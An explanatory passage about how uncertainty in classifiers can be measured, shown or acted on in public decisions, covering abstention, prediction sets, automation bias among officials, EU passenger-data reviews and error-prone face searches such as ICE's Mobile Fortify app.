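*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, a review by Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), ranks ensembles of neural networks among the best methods of measuring uncertainty, and reports that their scores stay calibrated even when the data change. Ensembles are also among the methods that need the most computing, since the agency must train and run every model. For a few thousand visa files, that computing may cost little compared with an officer's time.

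An agency that buys its classifier may have no access to the inside of it. Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2020), in *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability*, add a second network that leaves the supplier's score unchanged and learns a number *β* for each case. With two categories, the score *p* then has a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*β* + 1))

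For the traveller at 0.62, this is about 0.20 if *β* is 5 and about 0.05 if *β* is 100. When Mena and colleagues tried the method on software that classifies opinions in text, the more uncertain answers were more often wrong, so rejecting the most uncertain cases improved accuracy. But the wrapper estimates only noise in the data. It can't detect that the supplier trained the model on too few people like the traveller, because doing so would require access to the model's parameters.

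### A "safe fail" for public decisions

Public agencies could make abstention part of their procedure. Kaiser, Kern and Rügamer (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions*, call this a "safe fail" option. They argue that an agency shouldn't put a person into a category that triggers action when the model is too uncertain to justify it. A caseworker should take over.

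Researchers tested a program that can abstain from classifying people, using anonymised German employment records to predict which job seekers would be out of work for more than a year. The fewer people the program classified, the more accurate those classifications were. It was good at recognising people who would soon find work and poor at recognising those who wouldn't, so abstention mostly helped to pick out people who were not clearly safe from long-term unemployment. The program predicted longer unemployment for non-German citizens and was less certain about them. When it classified everyone, it was least accurate for non-German women, and the gap between groups narrowed somewhat as it abstained more.

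Kaiser and colleagues object to a single threshold because two people with almost the same score can get opposite decisions. Abstention reduces this problem but does not remove it. At *d* = 0.3, a visitor who scores 0.69 goes to an officer and one who scores 0.71 gets a flag, but a tiny difference in score can no longer decide between a flag and a clearance. The proposal also assumes that caseworkers are more accurate than the program. Amsterdam's tests are a reason to check this first, since the city's caseworkers had their own biases.

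An American probation department came close to using prediction sets. It had used machine learning since 2007 to forecast who would be arrested again, and people with good forecasts received light supervision. While the department was considering a major revision, Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021), in *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, trained a new model on half of 102,555 people's records and tested it on the other half. The model had three possible labels: no arrest, arrest for a nonviolent crime and arrest for a violent one. When its single forecast was "violent", it was wrong 69% of the time, largely because they had trained it to treat missing a violent offender as a much worse error than a false alarm.

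For one person, the model gave probabilities of 0.34 for no arrest, 0.27 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.38 for a violent one. The most likely label alone would have been "violent". With an accepted error rate of 30%, the prediction set contained "violent" and "no arrest", and at 5% it contained all three labels. A probation officer seems unlikely to order home detention on the basis of either set. Kuchibhotla and Berk also calibrated the sets separately for each forecast, so that the error rate applies among people forecast to be violent, which is closer to what officers want to know.

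They presented this as a demonstration of concept, and the German study was also a test on past records. Both studies show that agencies could use these methods, but neither documents an agency relying on them. Wisconsin courts use a simpler method. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores on condition that every report carry written warnings, including one that studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders. The warnings are the same for every defendant, so a judge can't use them to identify which scores are doubtful. West Yorkshire Police sort reoffending scores into low, medium and high, but "medium" describes the level of risk, not how uncertain the prediction is.

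### Who gets no label

Abstention tends to affect some groups more than others. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted the people in a standard income dataset into groups with identical answers to every question. 37% of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. Estimates about small groups are less certain, so a program that abstains when its confidence is low will abstain on minorities most often.

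The classifier that O'Neill and Costello propose abstains only when the evidence rules out both labels. If exactly 50 of 100 identical people belong to a category, for example, either label would be wrong for half of them. The classifier labels people in small groups by looking at the broader groups they belong to. This would spare the traveller a manual check triggered by her unusual route, but she might prefer the check to being judged according to people who are less like her.

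Abstention can make a classifier less accurate about the people it still labels. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) cites a finding by Jones and colleagues that accuracy can fall for some groups while it improves overall. Suppose a model is right about 60 of 100 people in a minority. If it abstains on 40 of the 100, including 30 it would have classified correctly, it is right about only 30 of the 60 it still labels. Its accuracy for the group falls because it was confident in most of its mistakes and so did not abstain on them.

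Prediction sets raise the same issue. With two possible labels and no empty sets, an average set size of 1.4 in a group means that 40% of its members got both labels. Cresswell and colleagues compared prediction sets across age groups, using photographs of people and 20 occupations as labels. Giving each age group its own threshold reduced the largest gap in coverage from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6. But the largest gap in average set size grew from 0.75 labels to 3.16, because including the correct label more often for people the model classifies less accurately requires listing more labels for them. Liu and colleagues found the same conflict across four tasks in 2026.

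Both research teams recommend equalising set sizes rather than coverage, because larger sets were less useful to the people (or, in the 2026 study, language models) choosing an answer. I would hesitate to apply that advice at a border, because a traveller who would have left on time is better off with "risky or not risky" than with a wrong "risky", provided the larger set doesn't itself cause her trouble.

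Equal coverage across large groups can also hide differences within them. Suppose the prediction sets are right for 98% of female students and 82% of female workers, and for 82% of male students and 98% of male workers. If each sex is half students and half workers, men and women both have 90% coverage. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust the nonconformity scores to reduce such gaps while keeping the guarantee for each large group, and they derive a limit on how far any method can do so.

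### What happens to the undecided

If travellers who get "no label" are held for an hour in a side room, a classifier that withholds labels when it is uncertain will send members of minorities there more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem under British law, using credit and reoffending as its cases. When the program abstains, people wait longer and depend more on which official they get. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think abstention may fail that test, because an organisation could instead recalibrate its model or show the prediction with a warning.

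Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning, which they call selective friction. The official always sees the label, and a yellow flag appears beside it when the entropy of the score is too high. Everyone goes through the same process, and no information is lost. In the traveller's case, though, the officer would still read "high risk". The benefit depends on how officers respond to the flag, and Sargeant and colleagues accept that the warning could lead to worse decisions.

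Abstention is most useful when it leads an officer to request a specific missing fact, such as an employer's letter that the form left out, and the traveller keeps her permission to travel until someone finds a reason to withdraw it. If the officer gets only the form the program had, the best argument against abstention holds, which is that the officer can't predict the future any better than the model can. The agency should also count the traveller's waiting time in *d*. If the check would make her miss her flight, *d* may be so high that the program should hardly ever abstain, and the agency needs a quicker check.

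### Whether a calculated doubt is still doubt

Amoore's argument suggests a deeper objection. The traveller got two labels because 0.38 and 0.62 are both below 0.70, which is as mechanical as flagging her because 0.62 is above 0.60. An official could treat "undecided" as a third category with its own queue and never wonder about her. Schuster compares abstaining programs with what philosophers call suspension of judgement, and concludes that some types of program come closer to it than others.

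Bhatt and colleagues take the more practical view that a measure of uncertainty is a form of transparency, because it helps people recognise when a model lacks the knowledge for a task. They add that a badly calibrated measure gives false information. I think the practical view is right about the flag, because when a program abstains, the words "high risk" don't appear in the traveller's file, and an officer who wants to refuse her has to find a reason. Sargeant and colleagues would have officials record whether they agreed with an uncertain prediction and why. This would at least leave evidence that someone had thought about the case.

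Amoore's objection is much stronger when the doubt is about the categories. A benefits office could give a claimant the set "fraud or no fraud" and guarantee that it contains the recorded label. If the claimant's complaint is that the office records honest mistakes as fraud, the set will not include that complaint, whatever error rate the office chooses.

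## What officials do with a flag

An officer who sees "high risk" next to a traveller's name can still let the traveller in. If the officer weighs the flag against other evidence, this may restore some of the doubt that the threshold removed. If the officer follows flags out of habit, the review is little more than a formality.

That habit is called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence or to stop looking for other evidence. It can lead an officer to refuse someone because of a wrong flag, or to admit the visitor at 0.58 because no alert appeared. Human review of flags can catch only the first kind of error, since nobody reviews a case that has no flag.

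### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow a machine selectively, accepting its advice when it matches what they already believe about a group. Researchers in the Netherlands tested for this tendency, called selective adherence, and for automation bias. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. They found no evidence that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert.

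A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again, whether the prediction came from a machine or a person made no significant difference. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

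Selective adherence can lead to unequal decisions even when a classifier flags two groups equally. Suppose the border agency's classifier wrongly flags 100 people in each group. If officers clear 80 in one group and 50 in the other, they wrongly refuse 20 people in the first and 50 in the second. An audit of the classifier alone would miss this disparity. Amsterdam tested its model and its caseworkers separately, but an agency that uses both needs to test them together.

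### A few seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to security work. After five untimed practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI, and was described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

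Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a modest background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points.

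But a person who switches isn't necessarily biased. In the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, the average participant got 2.65 out of 5 right, hardly better than chance. Participants saw their results after each round, so they knew how poorly they were doing and had good reason to listen to an adviser.

For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to answer correctly, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%.

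Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training, which includes teaching about AI, probably explains the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who can do a task themselves need less advice. If the cadets' skill is the main reason, a border agency might gain more from teaching its officers to check a work contract than from teaching them how AI works.

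The cadets were influenced by what they were told about the adviser. By one measure, they switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate either way (11.7% and 11.4%). In this experiment, the description had nothing to do with how often the adviser was right. An agency that tells its officers a system has been thoroughly tested may therefore get the same deference whatever the tests found.

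Distrusting a system can also be dangerous. When the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress, according to Kahn and colleagues. Horowitz and Kahn give an example of excessive trust. In 2003, the Patriot missile system made errors in automatically identifying targets, which contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The organisation operating it was used to leaving it on its automatic settings.

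### Whether a confidence score helps

An agency could show its officers how uncertain each of the classifier's predictions is. In an experiment with 445 people, participants made better decisions when they saw a prediction with a picture of its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone or no prediction. A second experiment, with 600 people, found no meaningful difference between kinds of picture, such as a needle on a dial or a plot of dots. When 184 people solved logic puzzles with a program's help, well-calibrated confidence scores made their decisions about 20% more accurate.

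*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several less encouraging trials, in which showing people a program's uncertainty changed how much they relied on it but not how well they decided. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, people struggled with the same cases that the program was unsure about, so they had no better answer than its advice.

This may explain much of the disagreement between the trials. A person can often solve a logic puzzle by thinking harder, but that isn't true of a forecast about a stranger. Suppose the label "high risk" is correct for 62% of visitors who score 0.62, and an officer with nothing but the form would judge 55% of them correctly. If seeing the number leads her to rely on her own judgement instead of the label, she will make more mistakes. An officer who can phone the visitor's employer might judge about 80% correctly, and she can use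 the number to decide which calls are worth making.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedged wording made people less confident in a program's answers and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. They became warier of right answers as well as wrong ones. So an agency whose software puts "possible match" above every result, as one of CBP's social media tools does, shouldn't expect the phrase to help officers tell a good match from a bad one.

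People also learn from experience how far to trust a program. Rechkemmer and Yin, whose work the same paper describes, found that whether people accepted a program's answers depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the program's stated confidence. In a betting game, even a few wrong answers given with high confidence damaged players' trust and their results, and trust recovered very slowly. A border officer rarely finds out whether the program was right about the travellers she refuses.

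Officials may need some explanation along with the number. In one trial, people performed no better when shown the program's uncertainty than when shown only its recommendations. When the researchers added guidance about the program's strengths and weaknesses, participants more often relied on their own judgment when they were right to do so. The border agency's guidance could say, for example, that the classifier has data on only eight visitors from the traveller's route and has never been given a letter from an employer.

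### When the program gives several answers or none

Far more has been written about the mathematics of prediction sets than about how people use them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers lack a deep understanding of how the sets work as decision aids. In a large image-labelling experiment, sets helped people no more than a single suggestion did on easy pictures. They helped somewhat more on pictures unlike those the classifier had been trained on, especially when the sets were short.

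Cresswell and colleagues recruited 600 people online for three tasks, one of which was guessing occupations from photographs. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a fixed number of likely labels, and two groups of 50 each saw a different kind of prediction set. Everyone did 20 practice trials and then 50 that counted. They earned money for correct answers and learned the right answer after every response, so those who saw prediction sets had 70 chances to learn how far to trust them. Officers who don't get this feedback might use prediction sets quite differently.

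The clearest evidence about abstention comes from a task unrelated to security. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to decide whether 30 phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Ten phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". A simulated program always suggested the right label for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, it gave one group the right label, another the wrong label, and a third no label.

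On the ambiguous phrases, people who saw the right label chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 69% for those who saw no label and 42% for those who saw the wrong one. About half of the people who received suggestions said the suggestions hadn't influenced them, including 56% of those who received wrong ones. Participants rated the abstaining program just as competent and trustworthy as the others, which should reassure an agency that worries about officers losing faith in a program that abstains.

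These results allow a rough estimate of how good a suggestion must be before it is better than silence. A right label raised accuracy by 7 points and a wrong one lowered it by 27, so suggestions on ambiguous cases help on balance only if more than 27/34 of them, about 79%, are right. A label that is right 62% of the time, like the traveller's, would give an average accuracy of

0.62 × 76% + 0.38 × 42% ≈ 63%

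which is below the 69% that people managed on their own. The exact figures won't carry over to a border. Each group had only about 36 people, and the 7-point gain from right labels could be due to chance, though if it were, silence would look better still.

### What volunteers can't show about officials

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker among studies that gave experts a task resembling their real work, and these included all four studies that found no bias. People paid a small sum for an online task may not bother to check the machine's advice.

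A count of 13 studies can't establish how officials behave, and the survey doesn't suggest that experts are immune. It also notes that most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions, which are harder than many other tasks and may lead people to rely more on a machine. A flag for a future overstay is also a prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that automation bias also appears in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

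Officials face pressures that volunteers don't, and not all of them encourage careful checking. An official can lose her job for letting the wrong person through. She may also be looking at her four-hundredth flag of the week at the end of a night shift, and she may have colleagues who laugh at anyone who takes the system seriously, or a supervisor who counts her overrides. To learn how these pressures affect decisions, researchers have to observe officials at work.

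### Four matches in five discarded

Airlines send booking data on passengers entering or leaving the EU to a Passenger Information Unit in each country concerned. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. A staff member must then review each match and confirm or discard it. In 2019, the software selected 0.59% of passengers for further examination, and the units referred 0.11% of all passengers to the police or other authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020).

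Out of every million passengers, the software picked out 5,900 and the units passed on 1,100, so about 81% of the matches went no further. In 2018 the software matched a much smaller share of passengers, 0.25%, yet the units passed on only 0.04%, which left out about 84% of the matches. The units evidently don't just approve whatever the software gives them.

The Commission regards the figures as proof that the system is targeted, and its review includes some striking success stories. In one, passenger data revealed that three children were travelling alone to meet someone who turned out to be a convicted sex offender. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replied in a letter that these few stories have to be seen against the mass of data processed to obtain them.

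The figures show that reviewers reject flags, but not whether they reject the right ones. Staff who discarded four in five matches at random would produce the same percentages. To judge the reviewers, one would need to know how many of the 1,100 and how many of the 4,800 had anything to do with a serious crime. The Commission gives neither number, and the second would be very hard to find out.

The 81% figure also combines matches against databases with matches against the criteria. The Commission's example of a false positive is a passenger who has the same name as someone in a database, which a reviewer can often resolve with a date of birth or passport number. Matches to the criteria are harder to resolve. National authorities told the Commission that the criteria include booking through a travel agency that traffickers use, taking a route that is longer and more expensive than necessary,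 and carrying luggage that doesn't suit the length of the trip. A passenger may have taken the longer route to visit an aunt, but a reviewer couldn't learn that from her booking. If most of the discarded matches were shared names, the 81% figure is weak evidence of how well people review matches to the criteria.

### At the passport desk

Border police use information that bookings don't contain. In *ID-entities, data and the sensory work of border control*, Møhl draws on fieldwork among border police at Copenhagen and Gibraltar airports to describe two situations in which officers examined travellers and their luggage and tried to imagine what the travellers intended to do. She argues that automated recognition works with what someone has already registered, whereas much of border control consists of assessing an unknown future by looking, listening and other "sensory work". The officer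 ends up judging a composite of the data on the screen and the impression the person makes, which exists only at that moment.

The officers in Møhl's fieldwork don't automatically act on what a screen shows. At Copenhagen Airport, a monitoring system shows passengers as red and blue dots, but officers don't need it to know that a crowd is forming, because they can hear it through the thin walls. The dots matter more to the private company that runs the airport, which uses them in negotiations about moving passengers through faster. In this case the system affects the officers' decisions more by limiting their time than by giving them information.

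The related research in Spain took place in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, where guards use cameras, sonar and other sensors to find people hiding or trying to cross. A signal from these devices is about what is there now, so a guard can often check it by opening the back of a lorry. An officer has no such way to check a flag about what a traveller will do in three months.

Sensory work can also cause errors. Danish police distinguish "Mr and Mrs Denmark" from "the suspicious types", whom officers are more likely to check. An officer uses her senses when she discards a flag because the passenger looks respectable, or confirms it because the passenger looks nervous. As the iBorderCtrl research showed, judging from someone's manner whether they are lying is only slightly better than guessing. If officers' impressions follow the same stereotypes as the flags, review will appear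 to confirm the flags without adding any evidence.

### Why the same flag gets different treatment

These settings differ in how much time they allow. The aircraft task allowed 7 or 10 seconds, and the designers of the British system Cerberus imagined 15. EU passenger data arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, which gives a unit time to look someone up. Yet research on whether time pressure increases automation bias has produced mixed results, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI. The effect may depend on the task, and the difficulty of verifying a machine's output may matter separately, since extra time is of little use to an officer who has nothing to check.

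Penalties for mistakes may also make a careful officer look biased. She weighs two errors, as the agency did when it set its threshold, but she considers the consequences for herself. Suppose a flagged passenger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and she thinks being blamed in an inquiry for letting a dangerous passenger go would be 5,000 times as bad as interviewing a harmless one. She will hold him, and showing her the system's estimate that he is 99.9% likely to be harmless won't change her mind, because she already knew that. To change what she does, the agency would have to change what happens to officers whose reasonable decisions turn out badly.

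A benefits caseworker might discard flags more readily than a border officer who sees the same score. She may face an angry claimant at her desk the day after a wrong accusation, and an overpayment she misses may never be traced to her.

Procedures can make it easier to accept a flag than to override it, or the reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. The same should apply to an officer who can accept a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to override it. The EU's passenger units partly reverse this, because a match goes no further unless a reviewer confirms it. Sargeant and colleagues propose that officials record whether they agreed with an uncertain prediction, and why. This would work best if agreeing took as much writing as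 disagreeing.

A system's usual accuracy also affects how closely people watch it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. EU reviewers discard four matches in five, so they constantly see that the software can be wrong. If better software got only one match in 50 wrong, far fewer people would be falsely matched, but reviewers might be less likely to notice each error.

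### Amoore's "impossible figure"

The passenger-data figures don't refute Amoore's objection to the human in the loop. A clerk who finds that two people share a name has found a new reason for doubt in a passport, rather than recovering doubt from the computation. That is enough if the aim is to stop a wrong flag from taking effect.

Amoore's argument is stronger when the reviewer has no such source. An officer with 15 seconds to read the same form the classifier used can only agree with the flag or guess whether the traveller will overstay. Showing the officer that the models disagreed, with scores from 0.30 to 0.94, would reveal some of the doubt Amoore has in mind. The trials suggest that this would help mainly if the officer could then act on it, for example by asking a question whose answer she can verify.

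A border agency could test how its own officers review flags by adapting a method from airport baggage screening, where software projects images of imaginary threats onto the X-ray screen so that screeners see more threats and supervisors can track their performance. The agency could add false flags to the officers' queue, attached to invented travellers whose documents show that they pose no problem, and count how many the officers reject. It could vary the names and nationalities to detect selective adherence, and show the score to only half the officers to see whether it affects their decisions. This test would cover only flags that evidence can disprove, not forecasts of what a real traveller will do.

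## Face matches treated as proof of identity

Officials can check a face match more easily than a forecast, because evidence such as fingerprints or an alibi can disprove the match. Yet American police have jailed people for months after wrong matches, and US immigration officials have told members of Congress that a match should count for more than a birth certificate.

### How a face search works

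Software at an automatic passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison between the traveller's face and the photograph in the passport. Police who have a picture of an unknown suspect need a one-to-many search, which compares that picture with every photograph in a database.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union brought for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, describes the steps. An operator loads the picture of the unknown person, called the probe image. The software finds the face, may resize or enhance it, and converts it into a numerical code called a template. In many systems the template is a list of several hundred numbers, and the similarity of two templates *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

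*s*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The software calculates a similarity score for every stored template. The closer the score is to 1, the more alike the searched face and the stored face are, as far as the software can measure. The software then returns the highest-scoring faces as a candidate list. Some systems include only faces that score above a threshold, while others return a fixed number, say 20, however low their scores are.

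As the complaint points out, a similarity score of 93% doesn't mean there is a 93% probability that the two pictures show the same person. Unlike the traveller's calibrated 0.62, the score can't be read as a probability until someone has checked, for that database and that sort of picture, how often faces with a score of 93% belong to one person. Some systems score faces from 0 to 1,000, which avoids confusion with a percentage.

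If a candidate list contains 20 different people, at least 19 of them are the wrong person, and all 20 are if the suspect's photograph isn't in the database. An officer who sees the whole list can hardly miss this, so the list preserves a good deal of doubt. The problem starts when someone picks one face and passes it on without the others.

### Why a larger database produces more wrong faces

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. At a passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller, that would be an excellent result. In a search, the software makes as many comparisons as there are photographs. If *f* is the false match rate and *N* the number of photographs of other people, then

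expected false matches = *f* × *N*

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

| Photographs compared | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 38.5 million | 38.5 | almost 100% |
| 200 million | 200 | almost 100% |

The last two rows match the size of real databases. Florida's FACES system, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driver's licence photographs. The figure of 200 million comes from press reports about Mobile Fortify, the app that US immigration agents use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) cites these reports in a letter to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

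The rate of one in a million is only an illustration, and a higher threshold would reduce it. The rate would have to fall to about one in 20 billion for only one search in 100 to produce a false match among 200 million photographs. But a higher threshold also makes the software miss more people who are in the database.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests both kinds of error. Each result applies to a particular algorithm, threshold and type of picture, so a low error rate on mugshots is weak evidence of accuracy on a phone picture taken in a car park. Error rates also differ between groups, and EPIC's letter cites NIST evaluations from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that they are higher for women and people of colour. If the false match rate for one group were ten times the illustrative rate, a search of 200 million photographs of that group would produce 2,000 false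 matches instead of 200.

### What a poor picture changes

People usually face the camera for a driver's licence photo or a mugshot, in good light and with nothing covering the face. Surveillance cameras record them from above, in shadow, half turned away or wearing a cap. Each of these conditions leaves the software less of the face to measure, and a combination leaves even less.

A poor picture can change who ranks first in a face search. Suppose that, with a clear picture, a thief's own licence photograph would score 0.95 and the nearest stranger's 0.80. With a blurred picture, the thief's photograph might score 0.70 and a different stranger's 0.75. The stranger is now at the top of the list, and nothing on the list shows that a better picture would have put someone else there. A threshold of 0.72 would make this worse by removing the thief and keeping the stranger.

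According to the ACLU complaint, the training materials for FACES say that poor images make results unreliable, but they set no minimum image quality and leave the user to decide whether two faces match. Users may not be able to make that decision well. The complaint puts the average error rate of professional face examiners on simulated search tasks at about 30%. Examiners working from a candidate list have to tell apart faces that the software selected because they look alike.

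### Mobile Fortify

Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used the Mobile Fortify app on American streets since 2025. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that when an agent points a phone at someone, the app scans the person's face and shows biographical information and whether the government has issued a removal order against them. EPIC adds that a "Super Query" can retrieve related data on vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms, and that ICE doesn't let people refuse the scan.

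Cox's description of the screen mentions neither a similarity score nor other candidates. If agents see neither, the interface removes the doubt before any official has made a decision. A Florida detective looking at 20 faces knows that most of them are wrong, but an agent who sees one name with a removal order seems to be reading a file. The details in that file may all be accurate, but about somebody else, and their accuracy makes a wrong match more convincing.

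ICE has apparently gone further. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had called a match a "definitive" determination of a person's status and had said agents could disregard a birth certificate. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* also reports that ICE told lawmakers to trust the app over a birth certificate. Both accounts are second-hand, and EPIC writes only that agents "apparently" have this discretion.

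ICE's view has some merit. A birth certificate has no photograph, so it can't show that the person holding it is the person it names. People also borrow and forge documents. In some cases a good face match is probably better evidence of who someone is.

ICE claims that the app determines immigration status. To do that, the software has to find the right person, and that person's record has to be correct and up to date. If each of these happened 95% of the time, independently of the other, both would happen only about 90% of the time. Even with a perfect face search, the app would give the wrong status for someone who became a citizen last month if her record still listed her as removable.

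When a face match and a birth certificate disagree, one of them is wrong or belongs to someone else, and a third piece of evidence could help settle which. The agent's phone can supply it, since Mobile Fortify also captures fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. But an agent who follows the rule that a match is "definitive" has no reason to use fingerprints as a check.

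### Two names for one woman

During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, agents twice used an app to scan the face of a woman they had detained. The app returned a different name each time, and both were wrong. The incident became public through a CBP official's testimony, which 404 Media obtained.

This case shows that the app can return a name for someone it has failed to identify, though one case can't establish an error rate. The disagreement between the two scans was also a warning sign for the agents, much as disagreement between trained models would be. If they had stopped after the first scan, they would have had one wrong name and no sign of a problem.

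As a simple safeguard, the app could take three pictures at slightly different angles and show a name only if all three produced the same one. Agreement wouldn't prove that the name was right, because a person with a close lookalike in the database might match the lookalike every time. But in Oregon the app would have shown no name, and the agents would have had to identify the woman by other means.

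If a match were definitive, the woman would have had two identities within a few minutes. An agent applying the rule in such a case has to choose which scan to believe, and the rule gives no basis for choosing.

### A lead or a determination

A DHS directive from September 2023 stated that face recognition used for identification "may not be used as the sole basis" for law enforcement or civil enforcement actions. In November 2025, EPIC and 24 other organisations asked the department to confirm whether the directive was still in force and, if it wasn't, to provide the current policy. They knew of no other American law enforcement agency whose policy let officers treat a match as a final determination.

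Other parts of the same department are more careful. CBP developed Mobile Fortify, but when there is a problem with a match at the border, its officers check other sources such as a passport. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, also falls back on identity documents. Agents on the street have reason to be less sure of a match, because most people there, unlike most people at an airport, don't carry a document with a photograph to check it against.

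DHS has called face recognition "inherently privacy sensitive" and said it requires safeguards. An internal analysis concluded that Mobile Fortify needed a privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided existing documents were enough. One of those documents covers biometrics from people under investigation or subject to removal. EPIC objects that agents scan anyone they happen to meet, including citizens.

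Mobile Fortify's interface may hide the uncertainty in a match, but the policy ICE described to lawmakers would keep that uncertainty out of the decision even if the screen showed every score. An agent who thought a match looked wrong could still follow the policy and detain the person.

### An app for local police and a lawsuit in Illinois

ICE plans to give a second app to local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies. The app would search hundreds of millions of images to verify people's immigration status, according to an internal DHS document that Cox obtained. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU called the document "embarrassingly cursory" and warned that police without training in immigration law would be making immigration decisions.

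The share of wrong names such an app returns depends on how many of the people officers scan are in the database. Suppose the app returns the right name for 95% of people whose photograph is in the database and no name for the other 5%, but gives someone else's name to one in five people whose photograph is not there. If officers scan 1,000 people and 900 are in the database, the app returns 855 right names and 20 wrong ones, so about 2% of the names are wrong. If only 100 are in the database, the same app returns 95 right names and 180 wrong ones, so about 65% are wrong. A larger database includes more of the people officers scan, which helps, but it also contains more lookalikes.

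In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued DHS, ICE and CBP over their immigration operations in the area. The facial recognition app Mobile Fortify is central to the suit's allegations about biometrics, according to Biometric Update. ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* reports that officials have complained that agents used the app on American citizens, including children.

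The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* summarises the legal claims. Illinois and Chicago argue that sending Border Patrol agents to a state without an international land border exceeded what Congress had authorised, broke the law on how agencies act, and violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. The government moved to dismiss the suit in March, and Judge Sara Ellis set 30 July for a ruling. The Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing. The claims concern the agents' authority more than the app's accuracy, so Illinois could win without any court deciding how much weight a match deserves.

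### The Jacksonville arrests

In 2015, detectives at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida ran a poor-quality photo through the face-search system FACES in a case involving $50 worth of crack cocaine. The software indicated low confidence in the match. According to the ACLU complaint, an analyst nevertheless sent Willie Allen Lynch's photograph and criminal history to officers and asserted that he was the likely culprit. The analyst didn't mention the software's low confidence. Lynch said the match was false, but he couldn't get enough of the evidence before trial to challenge it.

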